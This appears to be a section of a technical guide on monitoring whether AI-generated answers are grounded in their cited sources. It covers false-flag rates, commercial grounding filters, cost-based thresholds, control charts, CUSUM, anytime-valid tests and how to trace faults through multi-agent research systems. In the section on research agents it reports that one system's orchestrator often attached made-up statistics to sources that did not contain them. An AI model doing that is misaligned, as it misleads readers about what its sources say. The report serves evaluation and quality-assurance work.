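### Why many flags are wrong

Contradicted claims are rare, so even a good judge produces many false flags. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page. Suppose a judge flags 90% of contradicted claims (its sensitivity, here counting a flag as the positive result) and passes 97% of all other claims (its specificity). For 10,000 claims, the results would be:

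| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| Not contradicted | 292 | 9,438 | 9,730 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 243 of the 535 flags are right, or about 45%. In general:

share of flags that are right = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, which is how common the failure is. With the same judge accuracy, 79% of flags would be right for a failure that affects 11% of claims, but only 3% for one that affects 0.1%. The most dangerous failures are often the rarest, so flags for them are often the least reliable.

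Longer answers are also more likely to be falsely flagged. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of sound claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 13 sound claims has a 1 − 0.97^13, or about 33%, chance of at least one false flag. A service that blocked every flagged answer would block about a third of entirely sound answers of this length.

Raising the specificity to 99.7% would make about 89% of flags right. Another option is to act only when two judges both flag a claim. If their errors were independent, 96% of the joint flags would be right, though the pair would catch only 81% of contradicted claims. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Human review is more dependable but slow. At three minutes per claim, checking the 535 flags from only about 770 answers would take about 27 hours. A busy service can have people review only a fraction of its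 flags, starting with high-stakes topics.

### Commercial grounding filters

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell filters that can compare an answer with its source text before the user sees the answer. Their documented thresholds apply to different things.

| Filter | Result | Documented threshold | What the threshold controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Score for the whole response | 0 to 0.99, with 0.7 as a suggested start for some uses | Whether to block or report the response |
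| Google check grounding | Score from 0 to 1 for the answer, and optionally for each claim | 0.6 by default | Whether a source counts as a citation for a claim |
| Microsoft groundedness detection | Yes or no, with the share of text that is ungrounded | None | – |
| Microsoft groundedness evaluator | Score from 1 to 5 | 3 by default | Whether a response passes a test |

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two tiers of Amazon's filter. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for those uses. The same response can get different scores from the two tiers, so a company that changes tier has to retest its threshold. The filter also combines all the sources before scoring,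 so a high score doesn't show that each citation is attached to the right claim.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that takes less than half a second. The check treats each sentence as one claim and counts a partly supported sentence as ungrounded. In one example, the first sentence of an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, and the second names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. The second sentence is only partly supported, so it gets no citation, and the answer scores 0.54.

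Google's overall score approximates the share of claims that are grounded, so it can easily miss one serious error in a long answer. If 12 of 13 sentences were fully supported and the other contradicted its source, the score would be around 0.92. An answer with a wrong drug dose could pass a threshold of 0.7 or even 0.9. Google's optional claim-level scores avoid this problem.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns yes or no and a slower one that explains its decision. Microsoft has optimised the detector's accuracy for English. Its *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes a separate evaluator that gives a score from 1 to 5, and a stricter version that returns only true or false.

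Microsoft's detection service can also rewrite ungrounded text to match the source. Microsoft advises development teams to decide whether to apply such corrections silently, send the answer to a person or block it. Silent correction is risky when false flags are common. With the judge in the example above, it would rewrite 292 claims that didn't contradict their sources to fix 243 that did. Silent correction could also replace a true statement with a false one if the source is out of date.

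### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A suggested threshold of 0.7 can't be right for every company, because the costs of a missed error and a false flag vary. AWS notes that a finance application may need a higher threshold, which blocks more responses. If a miss costs *M*, a false flag costs *F*, and *p* is the probability that a claim is faulty, flagging is worthwhile when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

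If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false flag, flagging breaks even at a probability of 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. A filter whose flags are right only 45% of the time can therefore be well worth using.

A response that a filter scores at 0.7 doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of being faulty, so the evaluator has to try candidate thresholds on labelled claims. The table shows an invented result for 10,000 claims, of which 270 are contradicted. It measures the harm from errors in multiples of the harm from one false flag.

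| Flag claims scoring below | Missed | False flags | Cost if a miss costs 3 | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 49 | 290 | 1,670 | 8,150 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 292 | 370 | 830 | 2,990 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1,460 | 1,480 | 1,620 | 2,260 |

The threshold that minimizes losses is 0.5 for minor errors, 0.7 for moderately serious ones and 0.9 for the most serious. A company could use a low threshold for questions about opening hours and a high one for questions about medicines.

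When costs are hard to estimate, a company can instead fix the share of sound claims that it is willing to flag. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a threshold this way from labelled examples. If *n* is the number of supported claims in the calibration set and *k* is how many of them a threshold wrongly flags, the method picks the highest threshold for which:

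(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target false-flag rate

With 300 supported claims and a target false-alarm rate of 3%, the threshold can wrongly flag up to eight of them. With fewer than 33 supported claims, no threshold meets the target. The guarantee on false alarms holds on average over possible calibration sets, and only while new claims resemble the calibration claims. A stricter version limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold, but it catches fewer errors.

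Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, and it did about as well as more complicated monitors. The quality of the score mattered more than the complexity of the monitor. When monitors were allowed to wrongly flag about 30% of correct solutions, those that used a dedicated checking model caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong ones, while those that used Mistral's own confidence in its words caught about half. Careful calibration can control false flags, but a monitor with a weak score will still miss many errors.

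### Control limits for a weekly rate

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time, with limits that it should rarely cross unless something has changed. The centre line can come from a stable reference period, as LIMSWiki's *Control chart* explains. Suppose an evaluator samples 250 answers a week, each with 13 claims, and 11% of claims were unsupported in the reference period. The limits follow in four steps:

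1. The weekly sample contains 250 × 13 = 3,250 claims.
2. With a design effect of 3.4, to allow for clustering within answers, the sample is worth 3,250 ÷ 3.4, or about 956 independent claims.
3. The standard error of the weekly rate, called sigma (σ), is √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 956), or 1.01 percentage points.
4. The upper limit is 11% plus a chosen number of sigmas. Two give 13.0% and three give 14.0%.

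With the three-sigma limit, chance alone causes a false alarm about every 741 weeks. If the true rate rises to 13%, each week's figure has a 17% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes about six weeks on average and has about a one in ten chance of taking more than 12. The two-sigma limit detects the same rise in about two weeks but gives a false alarm roughly every 44 weeks. That rate is reasonable for tickets, but pages should use the three-sigma limit.

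Treating all 3,250 claims as independent would give a sigma of only 0.55 points and a three-sigma limit of 12.6%. False alarms would come about every 19 weeks instead of every 741, and staff would soon learn to ignore alerts.

A larger sample shortens the time needed to detect a rise without adding false alarms. With 500 answers a week, the three-sigma limit falls to 13.1%, and a rise to 13% takes two to three weeks to detect.

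The baseline also needs enough data, because a four-week average has a standard error of about half a point. If the baseline is half a point too low, the two-sigma limit gives a false alarm about once every 14 weeks.

Judge errors make real changes look smaller. If a judge correctly labels 98% of supported claims and 57% of unsupported ones, a true two-point rise in the unsupported rate appears as about 1.1 points. The evaluator should plan the sample size around that smaller change. It still makes sense to chart the raw judged rate to detect change, because correcting it each week with a small new set of human labels would add noise. The corrected rate is more useful for deciding whether the unsupported rate is acceptable.

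An overall chart can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If medical questions make up 2% of claims and their unsupported rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points, which is well within the weekly noise. High-stakes topics therefore need their own charts, each with enough labelled claims. But adding charts increases false alarms, and ten independent charts with two-sigma limits would produce about one every five weeks.

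### Catching small, lasting rises

A control limit considers each week separately, so it can miss several slightly bad weeks in a row. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds them up. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. The method goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Each week, the evaluator updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + (this week's rate − baseline) ÷ σ − *k*]

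The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from building up in the total, and is usually half the shift the evaluator wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4.77, and the next five weekly rates are 12.5%, 12.8%, 11.9%, 12.9% and 13.0%. None of them crosses even the two-sigma limit, but the running total goes from 1.0 to 2.3, 2.7, 4.0 and 5.5, so it passes *h* and triggers the alarm in the fifth week.

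The table compares the average waits for the three rules, assuming that weekly rates are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Rise to 12% | Rise to 13% | Rise to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sigma limit | 44 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Three-sigma limit | 741 weeks | 38 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| CUSUM | About 740 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

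The CUSUM detects a rise to 12% almost four times as fast as the three-sigma limit, with about the same number of false alarms. It is slower to detect a large jump, so it works best alongside a control limit.

### Tests that allow continual checking

Every check of the data adds a chance of a false alarm. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70% with the two-sigma limit and 7% with the three-sigma limit. Someone who checks a live dashboard every day and runs an ordinary significance test each time will get even more false alarms.

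*Anytime-valid* tests solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. They do so with wider margins of error, so a single check is less likely to detect a real change. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that such tests suit deployed language models because people use the models repeatedly and adapt to their answers.

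Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine an anytime-valid test with judge labels. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It collects a few items with human labels and many more with only judge labels.
2. It combines the two in a prediction-powered estimate of the current error rate.
3. It averages the error rate over all steps since monitoring began, and calculates a lower bound for that average.
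4. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the baseline rate plus a tolerated increase.

In the language-model experiment, the monitor tracked the error rate of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from public tests. The monitor used one human label and 15 judge labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 with human labels alone.

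Adding judge labels modestly shortened the delay after the crossing, from about 250 steps to 220, and the monitor had used about 500 human labels by the time of the alarm. Better judges helped more. The alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with the weakest judge. Both results used a setting that automatically reduces the weight of poor judge labels. Without it, the weakest judge's alarm came at step 528, almost no improvement on human labels alone.

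False alarms stayed below the 15% target in a test with no harmful change. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, because new human labels correct the judge at every step. It assumes that the human labels are right and that people label a random sample of current items. For citations, the safest unit is each answer's share of unsupported claims, because claims from the same answer aren't independent.

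Averaging over the whole period can make the test slow to detect a problem in a service that has run well for a long time. Suppose the unsupported rate is 11% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 17%, and the tolerated increase is two points. The average since the start passes 13% only after another 25 weeks, and the alarm comes later still. The evaluator can restart the test after each known update, but each restart adds a chance of a false alarm. The test is therefore better for showing that a lasting breach has occurred than for detecting a sudden fault.

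### Statistical change and acceptable level

A control limit is based on past performance, so it doesn't show whether an error rate is acceptable, which depends on the consequences of the errors. With a large enough sample, a rise in the unsupported rate from 11% to 11.5% can be statistically clear but too small to matter. A service whose unsupported rate has always been 20% may never trigger a change alarm, even if its owner considers anything above 15% unacceptable.

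The organisation should therefore set the acceptable level separately, before seeing the results. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose written requirements for each category of risk and a review whenever a model update fails one. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. For citations, the cost comparison used for flags is a reasonable starting point.

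Sampling error leaves a range in which the evaluator can't tell whether the rate is acceptable. With 250 answers and an acceptable level of 15%, a measured rate above about 16.9% is good evidence of a breach, and one below about 13.1% is good evidence that the service meets the requirement. Between those figures, it makes sense to label more answers. Uncertainty about the judge widens the range.

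Sample size also affects whether a rise in the failure rate from 8% one month to 10% the next can be distinguished from noise. If each month's sample has 250 answers with 13 claims each, and the design effect is 3.4, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers a month, it is about three standard errors, so something has probably changed. Whether two more failures in every 100 claims justify a repair still depends on the topic.

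### Finding the cause of an alarm

The change often begins well before the alarm. On a CUSUM chart, the last week with a total of zero gives a rough starting date. The evaluator can compare this date with a log of updates to the model, search system, instructions and judge. The following checks then separate the likely causes.

To detect judge drift, the evaluator should keep a fixed audit set of saved answers, pages and human labels, and rerun the judge on it. Because the set doesn't change, any difference between the judge's labels from one run to the next comes from the judge. Suppose 15 of 300 labels differ from last month, with 12 moving to "unsupported" and three to "supported". If both directions were equally likely, 12 or more of the 15 would move to "unsupported" less than 2% of the time. The net change of nine labels, or three percentage points, could fully explain a rise in the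 unsupported rate from 11% to 13%.

Small changes to a judge can have large effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that choices such as prompt wording and model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Its tasks came from business research, so citation labels may be more stable. Filter settings can also change by accident. According to AWS, updating a Standard-tier filter without naming the tier resets it to Classic, which scores the same responses differently.

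Even if the audit labels are stable, people should still label some new answers, because the judge may be doing as well as before on old material but badly on a new kind of question.

**Query mix.** The evaluator should calculate the failure rate for each type of question, then weight the new rates by the old shares of traffic. In the earlier example, a service's everyday, news and medical questions gave an overall unsupported rate of 8.6%. Suppose news grows from 8% to 30% of claims and its unsupported rate rises from 12% to 16%, while everyday questions fall from 90% to 68%. The overall rate is now 10.6%, but with the old shares it would be 8.9%, so most of the rise depends on the growth in news questions. A fixed panel of queries provides a second check.

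If more cited pages fail to open, the evaluator should check whether they were already dead when the system wrote the answer. If they were, the search index is probably out of date. If they opened at the time, the evaluator may be fetching pages too late. A rise in blocked pages may only mean that more websites refuse automated requests.

To check whether retrieval caused an alarm, a provider can have the model answer the same questions again using passages saved before the alarm. If 11% of claims are unsupported with the old passages and 14% with new ones, the search system or the pages themselves have probably changed. The test needs several runs because a model can cite different pages even when the material is identical. An outside evaluator usually can't run this test and has to compare the cited pages instead.

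If the current model does worse than the old version on the same saved passages, the model update is the likely cause. If the old version is no longer available, its saved answers have to serve as the comparison. Providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. Chishti and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on faults in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

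In a small test, researchers found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suggest the provider may have changed something without announcing it, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness is also plausible. They acknowledge that deployers often can't distinguish new model weights from changes to safety rules, changes to the serving system or chance.

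### Locating the fault among research agents

Research systems are harder to diagnose because several agents pass text to one another. Typically, search agents summarise pages, research agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A citation can disappear or move to the wrong claim at any handover.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* introduces a method for tracing each bad sentence back through the system. It compares each agent's output with the material that agent received, starting from the final report. If the agent made no mistake, the method moves back to whichever agent supplied the supporting text. It distinguishes four errors:

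- *hallucination*: the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence;
- *uncited input reliance*: the sentence depends on input that had no citation;
- *uncited output*: the input had citations, but the agent dropped them all;
- *insufficient citations*: the agent kept some citations but lost others that the sentence needs.

The researchers tested three open-source systems on 20 questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the research agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, because many of the research agents' mistakes never reached the report. A team that looked only at each agent's error rate would have underestimated how many of the final errors came from the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

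The other systems failed differently. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the source documents, which looks like an ordinary software fault. In TrajectoryKit, which used a smaller model throughout, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it, so fixing the citation format would not have helped much.

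The researchers then tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the source pages instead of the research agents' notes. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

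The reports' quality score barely changed. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so chance may account for some of the five-point gain. The diagnosis also relies on a judge that matched people's labels on 76% of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. The judge is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but a person should read some of the traced errors before the team rebuilds anything.

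### Acting on the result

Xie lists several responses to an alarm: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature. The choice depends on the cause. If the judge has drifted, the provider should recalibrate it and can keep the product running. A faulty search update may justify going back to the previous index. If the system is giving dangerous medical answers, the provider should suspend those answers while it investigates.

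After a repair, the evaluator should keep the old baseline until several weeks of results show that the rate has recovered. Resetting it immediately could make the worse rate the new baseline. If the judge has changed, the evaluator should run the old and new judges on the same saved answers and recalculate the baseline with the new one. Otherwise, the next alarm may reflect only the change of judge.
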